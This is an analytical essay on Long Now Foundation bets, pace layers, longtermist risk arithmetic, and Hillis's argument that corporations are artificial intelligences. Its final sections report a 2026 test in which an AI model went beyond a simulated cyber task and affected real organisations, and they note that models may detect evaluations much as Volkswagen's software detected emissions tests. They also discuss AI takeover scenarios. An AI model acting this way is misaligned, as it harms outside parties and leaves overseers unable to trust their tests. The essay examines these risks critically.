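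In 2011 Hillis himself used Long Bets to predict that by the end of 2020 a controlled fusion experiment would produce more harnessable energy than it took to ignite. Nobody challenged him, and Long Now's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) marked the prediction as not yet fulfilled. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it, though far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid.

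### Kapor against Kurzweil

The first bet on the register, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), is about machine intelligence. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus and later served on the foundation's board, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet against him. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to tell them apart. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

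Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure. Three judges each interview the computer and three human "foils" for two hours apiece, making 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
2. When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

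It must do so before the end of 2029. A committee will settle the details, with one member for each bettor and a third whom those two choose.

The published rules leave open how many trials the machine must pass in a session of at least three, and this detail could decide the bet. Suppose the machine is so convincing that the judges can only rank the candidates at random, and each marks the lowest-ranked one as the machine. The machine then has an even chance of reaching the top half, and ties, which count in its favour, raise its chance of passing a trial to 9/16, or 56 per cent. Over three trials, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − (7/16)³, about 92 per cent, while its chance of passing all three is (9/16)³, about 18 per cent.

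Kapor argued that people learn mostly by experience and that much of what they know about bodies, places and feelings is tacit. He thought a machine that learned from books would lack this knowledge and a clever judge would notice. Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's processing power before 2020. He estimated that power at 20 million billion operations a second, based on a hundred billion neurons with a thousand connections each and 200 transactions a second per connection. He also expected scientists to work out the brain's methods by scanning it, and thought a machine that had mastered basic language could then read everything.

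Neither man foresaw that engineers would get fluent conversation by training networks on enormous amounts of text, without first understanding the brain. Kapor had thought book learning could produce only a kind of idiot savant. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people talk to a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Judges picked GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a human persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time. A two-hour test with a determined judge is much harder, but models have improved a great deal since that study.

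The bet is still open. Kelly writes in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that Kapor was once willing to quadruple the stake. By October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil's side an 85 per cent chance on Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). The remaining doubt is largely about whether anyone will build a suitable contestant. A commenter on another forecasting question, *AGI When?*, argued that no company will train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. The machine would also have to hide what it does better than any human. If Kapor won because the machine was too honest or too clever to pass as human, that would not show he was right about machine intelligence.

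### Rees against Pinker

Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event", using "bioerror" to mean an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker challenged the prediction, and in 2017 it became a $400 bet. The casualties, which included people who needed hospital treatment, had to occur within a six-month period beginning no later than 31 December 2020.

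Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and that no regulation could reliably stop them all. Pinker replied that vivid scenarios seem more likely than they are, that pessimists get credit for being serious, and that few people want senseless destruction. He also noted that a cult's attack in Oregon had made 751 people ill and killed none, the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five, and a leak of Soviet anthrax had killed 66. These cases are fair evidence about past attackers, but weaker evidence about what people could do as the technology became cheaper and more widespread.

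COVID-19 caused well over a million casualties, but whether Rees had won depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or spread naturally from animals. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) explains that they had set no rigorous criteria because neither man had expected the cause to be so unclear. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this criterion from Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved to "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won under the criterion they had agreed on.

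The science writer Matt Ridley, who co-wrote a book favouring the laboratory theory, thinks Rees should have won. He points out that most of the agencies had taken no position, that China's was never going to blame a Chinese laboratory, and that Public Health England no longer existed. Pinker, who won the bet, told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, which means he thought Rees's prediction had probably come true. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak, but he hoped nobody would ever find out, because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China.

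The bet was settled under its rules, but the result reflected how willing health agencies were to speak and didn't establish where the virus came from. Anyone who wants to learn from catastrophes will face this problem again, because the institutions best placed to investigate may have reasons not to.

### Pace layers and a technology that speeds them all up

Brand contributed a model for thinking about fast technology, which he called pace layers, in his book *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999). He adapted it from the architect Frank Duffy, who had noticed that the parts of a building wear out at different rates. Brand divided civilization into six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. People try things out in the fast layers, while the slow layers preserve what works and limit the damage from what doesn't. Problems arise when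 one layer forces its pace on another. Brand's example was the Soviet Union, where the state imposed the rhythm of five-year plans on commerce and art while ignoring the limits of culture and nature.

AI does not fit this model well. *Attention is All You Need*, an essay by deepfates (2026) for the foundation's journal, begins with a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet, an AI model that its maker had retired. The mourners described a mind they had met and did not mention matrix multiplication. Then deepfates argues that earlier technologies spread gradually through society, but AI already speaks society's languages and can find its way around its bureaucracies. It can share attention with people, communicate intentions and coordinate action, so it speeds up all the layers at once.

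If AI sped up every layer equally, governance would stay proportionally as far behind commerce as before. Unequal acceleration seems more likely. If products change every year and a law takes ten years, ten generations of products appear before the law catches up. If AI then makes commerce ten times faster and law-making only twice as fast, fifty generations appear. A model can draft a bill in minutes, but elections are held on set dates and judges need time to hear both sides. Nature will hardly speed up, since an oak still takes 150 years to grow large enough for a beam.

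Brand's model is useful here because it draws attention to the slower parts of society that restrain the faster ones. But it includes no measurements, so it can't be used to tell useful slowness from mere delay. A parliament that takes ten years to regulate a dangerous machine may be working at the natural pace of governance and still act too late.

### Kelly's case against a superhuman AI

Kelly, who sits on the foundation's board, doubted that such machines were coming. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in *Wired* in 2017, he argued that the fear of a machine takeover relied on assumptions without evidence. He wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and that machine minds will be specialised, as human minds are. He also argued that cost will limit the copying of human thought in silicon, that nobody has shown that intelligence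 can grow without limit, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce progress, because experiments take time.

The point about dimensions is weaker than it looks, because a machine that beats people on every dimension can be called smarter without a single scale. Vinge had already defined the Singularity in 2007 in terms of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

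Most AI developments since 2017 count against Kelly's argument. A single general-purpose model can now hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Companies built such models without copying the brain, so the cost of copying it hardly mattered. The models' abilities are still uneven, as Kelly expected. His point about experiments has held up best, because faster thinking doesn't shorten a five-year drug trial. But AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers, so this obstacle is smallest in the field where progress could speed up further progress.

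### Long-term thinking and longtermism

Brand, Kelly and Vinge could disagree this much within one programme because the foundation's idea of long-term thinking doesn't include a theory of what to do. Longtermists and existential risk researchers have such a theory, or at least a method. They decide where effort should go by estimating how likely various disasters are and how much people could reduce those risks.

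In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Cirkovic brought together work on dangers from asteroids to AI, and suggested that ten million deaths would clearly count as a global catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom calculated that if the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, cutting the risk of losing it by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that in the most important decisions people face today, effects on the far future matter most. They accept that effects generally fade over time, but give extinction as one exception.

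The strongest reason to estimate risks and rank causes is that money and attention are limited. A foundation that does not rank causes still spends its time on some of them, and it has trouble explaining why a library or a clock should come before vaccines. Numerical estimates also make disagreements easier to see. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises a forecasting tournament in which the median specialist put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1 per cent, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a good forecasting record, put it at 0.01 per cent.

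That hundredfold gap is also the best argument for the foundation's approach. If careful people differ so widely, a ranking of risks may depend more on whose estimates it uses than on the risks themselves. Counting very large future populations makes this worse, because a tiny and doubtful probability multiplied by 10¹⁶ lives can outweigh everyone who is suffering now. Long-term thinking means paying attention to the future without making every decision depend on such a calculation. It also leaves room for modest work, such as preserving languages and practical knowledge, that would help survivors of many kinds of disaster.

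The longtermists have the better method for choosing where the next million dollars should go, provided they report how uncertain their inputs are. The foundation's approach is better suited to an earlier stage, when people have not yet noticed that their actions affect the distant future.

### The odds of lasting 10,000 years

If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity's chance of surviving the foundation's timescale of 100 centuries is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰.

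| Risk of extinction per century | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 90% |
| 1% throughout | 37% |
| One in six throughout | about 1 in 80 million |
| One in six this century, then half as much in each later one | 70% |
| One in six this century, then 0.1% | 75% |

The philosopher Toby Ord's writings suggest both the lowest and the highest rates. *Exaggerating the risks*, a critique of his work, quotes his argument that natural extinction risk cannot exceed 0.1 per cent a century, given how long humanity and similar species have survived. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, mostly from technology. He meant this figure only for this century and included more than extinction, so using it as a constant extinction rate is only illustrative.

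Something that faces a constant risk of destruction has at least even odds of lasting 10,000 years only if that risk is below about 0.7 per cent a century. A long future therefore requires risk to be low already or to fall soon. This is also a problem for longtermists. If humanity faced a permanent one-in-six risk each century, it could expect to survive only (5/6)/(1/6) = 5 more full centuries, so preventing a catastrophe in this one would save far fewer than Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. David Thorstad makes this objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). The usual reply is that the present is an unusually dangerous period that humanity can survive, but that needs its own argument, since new weapons might raise some risks even if space settlements lowered others.

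### When the decisive years may be close

Some forecasters think the most dangerous part is about to begin. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that all the update's authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

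Hillis complained in 1995 that people could not think past the year 2000, and a forecast like this could again keep people from thinking past a particular date. The forecast may be wrong about the date, as he was about his asymptote. But it is based on machines that already do research, while he extrapolated curves, so a failed prediction from the 1990s is a poor reason to dismiss it.

A longer horizon makes a deliberate slowdown easier to justify. Suppose a ten-year delay only postpones the benefits of advanced AI, and humanity has a future of H years if it avoids extinction. The delay loses ten years of benefits, while lowering the chance of extinction by d gains dH years on average, so the delay is worthwhile if d is greater than 10/H. For someone who looks fifty years ahead, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than 20 percentage points. For someone who looks 10,000 years ahead,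 it would have to cut the risk by more than a tenth of a point. If humanity could expect to last only another 500 years, the threshold would be two points.

This treats all years as equally valuable and leaves out people who might die waiting for a cure that AI could have found. It also assumes that a delay would reduce the risk. If only the more careful companies stopped, the others might build the same machines with less care, and we can't determine whether they would by choosing a value for H.

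## Hillis on corporations, states and machines that outlive their makers

Whether a slowdown would work depends on how the companies and governments that build AI behave. Hillis thinks these organisations are themselves artificial intelligences, with goals that none of their members chose. He came to this view after trying to evolve a thinking machine.

### Machines that come after us

The literary agent John Brockman interviewed Hillis for his book *The Third Culture* (1995) and put the chapter online as *Part Five: Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves* (Hillis and Brockman, 1996). Hillis said that engineering every piece of an intelligent machine would take three hundred years, so he preferred to let programs evolve. To evolve a program that alphabetized words, he started with random sequences of instructions and kept the best-performing 10 percent. He combined parts of the survivors to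 make new programs, added mutations and repeated the cycle. Each generation took a few milliseconds. The final program was more efficient than any he could have written, but he couldn't explain how it worked.

Hillis was fairly relaxed about letting an evolved program fly an aeroplane. He said that a human pilot is also a product of evolution that nobody fully understands, and that he trusted the pilot more than the carefully engineered plane. But a pilot wants to land safely, whereas an evolved program is selected only for passing tests. Anyone can check whether a program has sorted a list correctly, but no test covers every emergency in the air. Although companies now train language models differently, by adjusting billions of numbers to reduce errors, they also end up with systems that perform well and that they cannot fully explain.

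In the same interview Hillis placed thinking machines in a long sequence in which particles formed chemistry, chemistry formed life, single cells formed bodies, and people formed societies. He compared humanity to amoebas that cannot work out what they are creating, and called it "haughty" to think that people are the end product of evolution. He may be right, but a successor to humanity would not necessarily be an improvement.

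He took up the question of values twenty years later in *I Think, Therefore AI* (Hillis, 2015), an answer to the annual question on Brockman's website, Edge. He wrote that thinking machines will be ambitious and hungry for power and will design machines smarter than themselves. He said they will be able to hurt people and will not always act in people's interests. He compared them to children, who outlive their parents and ought to surpass them, and concluded that people must design human values into them, which he called the most important design problem of all time.

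One difficulty with this answer is that Hillis's evidence about ambitious machines comes from governments, companies and charities, which people designed to serve them but which developed goals of their own. If designers have never managed to keep an organisation's goals fixed, it isn't clear why they would succeed with a cleverer machine that goes on to design others. Suppose each generation of machines has a 95 per cent chance of passing on human values intact. The chance that those values survive twenty generations is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Machines that really held the values might become better at preserving them, so the odds could improve with each generation, but that makes it more important that the first generation holds them.

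### The argument of 2019

In "The First Machine Intelligences", his 2019 chapter in Brockman's collection *Possible Minds*, Hillis turned from future machines to existing organisations. He started from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had described armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood. Hillis added that even in Wiener's day they also depended on telephones and tabulating machines. He insisted that phrases such as "what China wants" are not metaphors. In his view, an organisation's goals are real because they direct what it does.

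His talk *Emergences* (Hillis, 2019), which Edge published that September, gives the argument in full:

1. Corporations and nation states are hybrids of people and technology, far more capable than any individual in some ways and much less so in others.
2. They are good at gathering resources, which they spend on becoming more capable, and they develop emergent goals, meaning aims that nobody chose for them.
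3. Information technology lets them grow without falling apart. It also stops employees from bending a rule that is unkind or makes no sense, because the computer will not let them.
4. Founders, shareholders, employees and customers all have some influence, but none of them is in control.
5. People should therefore learn to align these organisations with human goals before writing rules for hypothetical machines. Hillis thought this ought to be the easier job.

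Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had already made this comparison. He called corporations artificial creatures that act as intelligent agents in society, though he thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small.

Hillis's main example is Facebook, which helped conspiracy theorists find one another, though nobody there had decided it should. But this looks more like a side effect than a goal. If the groups had vanished, the company would have had no reason to bring them back as long as people kept looking at advertisements. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who took part in the discussion, offered a better example. A small restaurant has to make money and survive, but a huge chain can also try to shape food regulations and its customers' tastes. People don't open restaurants to change the law, so a chain acquires that aim as it grows.

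### Ashby's law and the limits of control

Hillis bases his fourth step on the Law of Requisite Variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. As Hillis describes it, a controller must have at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. An individual has far fewer states than a corporation, so he concludes that no individual can control one.

A dial with six positions, numbered 0 to 5, illustrates the law. Someone may knock the dial to any position, and the controller can either leave it there or turn it three notches. If the controller always responds the same way, the six disturbances give six different results. The best strategy is to leave the dial at 0, 1 or 2 and turn it from 3, 4 or 5 back to 0, 1 or 2, which reduces the six results to three. No strategy can do better, because each response can bring only one disturbance to a given position,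 so two responses can bring at most two there. By the same reasoning, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R results. The controller needs six responses to return the dial to 0 every time.

If the controller cares only whether the dial ends up in the lower half, at 0, 1 or 2, two responses are enough to guarantee that it does. The law therefore allows control of a few chosen outcomes even where it rules out control of every detail. For example, a government can limit the sulphur in fuel without knowing how any refinery schedules its work.

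The arithmetic also assumes that each response gives a different result for each disturbance. A reset button that always returns the dial to 0 breaks that assumption, so one response is enough. A court's power to dissolve a company is something like a reset button. A regulator can also match a company's complexity by employing many people and computers, although someone then has to control the regulator.

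So Ashby's law doesn't show that corporations are uncontrollable. Hillis has a stronger case when he says that heads of state and founders have less power than people imagine. A controller who chooses only a few outcomes to control also has to measure the right thing, a difficulty that the dial leaves out. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted, so regulators controlled emissions in the test but not on the road.

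### Has the balance of power shifted?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik accepted that corporations and states have goals and power of their own, but pointed out that people became much healthier as these organisations grew. She therefore saw no historical reason to assume that their goals must conflict with those of individuals. The physicist Seth Lloyd replied that in England between 1730 and 1850, life expectancy, nutrition and average height fell as factories took people from the countryside and worked them ninety hours a week.

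Gopnik and Lloyd could both be right, since a mill worker who died in 1840 got nothing from the gains that came later. Those gains also depended on sewers, trade unions and laws limiting working hours, which suggests that people can steer such organisations when they try. Hillis made much the same point as Gopnik in 2024, when he told Ferriss that a peasant today is better off than a king was a couple of centuries ago.

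The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed the claim that corporations could not grow very big before information technology, citing the East India Company. Hillis answered that the company was less tightly coordinated than a modern firm. Brooks then pointed out that it had its own information technology. Schools taught clerks to write in the same hand and do the same arithmetic, so the company could replace any clerk with another.

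The East India Company's later history also bears on Hillis's argument. The company conquered Bengal in 1757 and kept an army larger than most states had, but the British government took over its territories in 1858 and Parliament later dissolved it. People did eventually control a very powerful corporation, but it took them a century and a large rebellion, and millions of Indians had died in famines under company rule.

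Hillis replied to both critics that the balance of power is tipping. He said Google can check whether everyone follows a policy, which the East India Company could not do. Gopnik answered that Josiah Wedgwood had built pottery factories in the eighteenth century partly to do that, and that the telegraph had changed communication more than anything happening now. Hillis then explained that by "now" he meant a period that included railways and telegraphs. This fits the idea of the long now, but it weakens his claim, because a tipping point that lasts two hundred years is hard to distinguish from ordinary history.

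Tom Griffiths, who studies cognition, gave a better reason why doing the same thing more effectively can be dangerous. A badly chosen goal does little harm while whoever pursues it is bad at achieving it. For example, the flaws in a company's goal of capturing attention begin to matter when the company gets good at it.

Hillis was much gloomier by the end of the discussion than at the start. He said the opportunity to tax corporations properly had passed and that their emergent goals now controlled the world. This is hard to reconcile with his proposal to align them. It was also premature, because in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15 per cent. In 2025, however, the G7 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from important parts of it.

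He also asked whether a single cell is better off inside a body it cannot perceive. He thought that on the whole it is, even though it gives up the ability to reproduce. But a human body kills billions of its own cells every day for the good of the whole, so people have reason to be wary of becoming cells in something larger.

### Robots made of people

Gopnik mentioned that David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, had made a similar argument. Runciman (2023) says in *The Handover* that people have been building superhuman machines, in the form of states and corporations, since the seventeenth century. He starts with Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) described the state as an "artificial man" and compared it to a watch. The machine is made of people, but it is supposed to work whoever they are, even under a foolish king.

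Runciman disagrees with Hillis about intelligence. He thinks Hobbes's state is no smarter than its members, and that its power lies in acting on a scale no person can match. A state can start a nuclear war, for example, without being a superintelligence. His case is easier to defend than Hillis's because it does not depend on whether a corporation has a mind.

He also explains that modern states and corporations differ from Rome, which was also vast, because people can copy them from one country to another, much as they copy machines. Economic growth and life expectancy then rose so far that he calls the change the First Singularity. If AI brings a second, it will happen in a world that states and corporations already dominate. He therefore wants people to ask how these organisations will use AI and compete over it, and whether states, corporations and AIs might one day cooperate in ways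 that leave humans out.

### Why software might be different

The most detailed case against the comparison is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. A company can divide the design of an airliner among thousands of engineers and produce something far better than any of them could alone. But a company that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more than choose its best player. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three types of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) and places corporations closest to the collective type.

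Arbital lists several advantages that software could have over any company:

- **Speed.** Hiring more people does not make any of them think faster. A program that thought a hundred times faster than a person could do a year's thinking in under four days.
- **Copying.** A company has to recruit and train people who may misunderstand one another. Software can run more copies of itself as soon as it has more computers.
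- **Self-improvement.** A company cannot redesign its employees' brains, but an AI might rewrite its own program.
- **No need of human parts.** Executives fear prison, and even a tobacco company's staff would refuse to carry out a plan that killed everyone, themselves included.

Hillis's argument does not adequately address the last of these. People inside a harmful organisation can refuse orders, leak documents or work slowly, and no corporation has operated without people. According to Arbital, an AI's copies would also cooperate perfectly, but this is less certain, since copies with different tasks and information might conflict.

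However, the third step of Hillis's argument describes how a company could gradually lose its human restraint. Each time it replaces a clerk who might make an exception with a program that won't, it becomes a little more like the machine Arbital describes. At the Edge discussion, Hillis said that people should not picture runaway AIs as separate beings, because these AIs are becoming the brains of organisations that already have goals. On this view, learning to control corporations and learning to control AI are increasingly the same task.

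### Slow computers and long dictatorships

The historian George Dyson connected this to Hillis's clock, which he described as a very slow computer. He told the group that engineers had competed since the 1940s to build faster computers, but that the survival of the species depends on slow computing. His example was the immune system, which works because it has a very long memory. He also said that large organisations extend through time as well as space. They might keep useful knowledge for centuries, but they might also support a dictator for a thousand years.

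Gopnik doubted that organisations last just because they grow, citing the physicist Geoffrey West. In 2015 West and his colleagues estimated that publicly traded American companies have a half-life of about ten years, largely because other companies buy them. At that rate, roughly one in a thousand would last a century. A few institutions last far longer, such as the Catholic Church, which Runciman notes has survived for two millennia.

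Dictatorships have been shorter-lived for reasons that software could remove. Dictators die and their heirs quarrel, but engineers could copy a machine's goals exactly into its replacement and keep spares in several places. The petty tyrants in Hillis's 2026 essay fell when their supporters deserted them. A ruler whose police and officials were machines would need fewer supporters. The machines would still need electricity, repairs and a way of coping with changes their makers had not foreseen.

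The clock in Texas lasts by correcting itself against the sun. A society that hopes to last also needs ways to discover its mistakes, such as elections and a free press. A dictatorship that fixed its goals for a thousand years would be as durable as the clock, but it would have no way to correct those goals.

### Human intelligence on another substrate

In a December 2024 conversation with Ferriss and Kevin Kelly, Hillis explained language models with a story he had told long before, "The Songs of Eden". In the story, monkeys repeat one another's grunts. The catchiest grunts spread, and the monkeys get better at telling them apart, until these songs become human culture and the monkeys become people who can carry it. Hillis had predicted that people might make machines intelligent by infecting them with that culture. He thinks this has now happened through training data, and calls the result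 "human intelligence on an artificial substrate".

Hillis thought the models of 2024 were mostly imitating. His granddaughter could talk to an electrician in the right phrases without knowing what electricity was, and he thought AI was at a similar stage. He said people were overestimating current systems and underestimating later ones. He expected AI to be at a different stage within a year, and he was right about the pace. He also warned that intelligence may be easier to make than to understand. People already use computers the way brewers once made beer, following recipes that work without knowing why.

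Machine intelligence should at least be familiar if it is made of human culture, though that culture includes fraud and conquest as well as kindness. Companies then train their models to succeed at tasks, which can teach the models habits that nobody wrote down.

When Kelly asked him to rank his worries, Hillis did not deny that AI was an existential risk "for humans as we know them", but he thought AI was more likely to help people deal with climate change, epidemics and the danger of nuclear war. He also suggested that what is good about humans might continue in AIs.

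Hillis makes another guess in the same conversation that makes that last hope less reassuring. He suspects that consciousness is a small part of intelligence, perhaps a trick the brain uses to talk to itself, and that something could be very smart without it. If he is right, brilliant machines could replace humanity and feel nothing. Many people would say that most of what was good about humans would then be lost, even if the machines did a great deal of science. And even if the machines were conscious, that would not console the people they replaced.

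### From hypothetical machines to real ones

In 2019 Hillis said that superintelligent AI might take over the world someday, but that corporations were a real example now. Software has since become a real example too, though so far a much smaller one. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

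In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The evaluation group METR examined this argument in its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight", so it is a limited check on Anthropic's case.

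A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Griffiths's point about badly chosen goals applies here, since a flaw that does little harm in a weak model may do much more in a stronger one. Testing also has a weakness like the one Volkswagen exploited, because a model may realise it is being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that this may happen more often than the company believes.

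Hillis wanted people to align corporations first, but that order no longer works, because controlling the East India Company took a century and some forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human researchers within a year or so. Still, his point about corporations helps explain why the evidence on AI is so hard to judge. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from an internal report by Anthropic, which could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expected different terms in future. METR had far more access for the November review, although Anthropic could still redact non-public information. Governments could require that kind of access and forbid companies to veto what reviewers publish, without first working out how to control everything else a corporation does.
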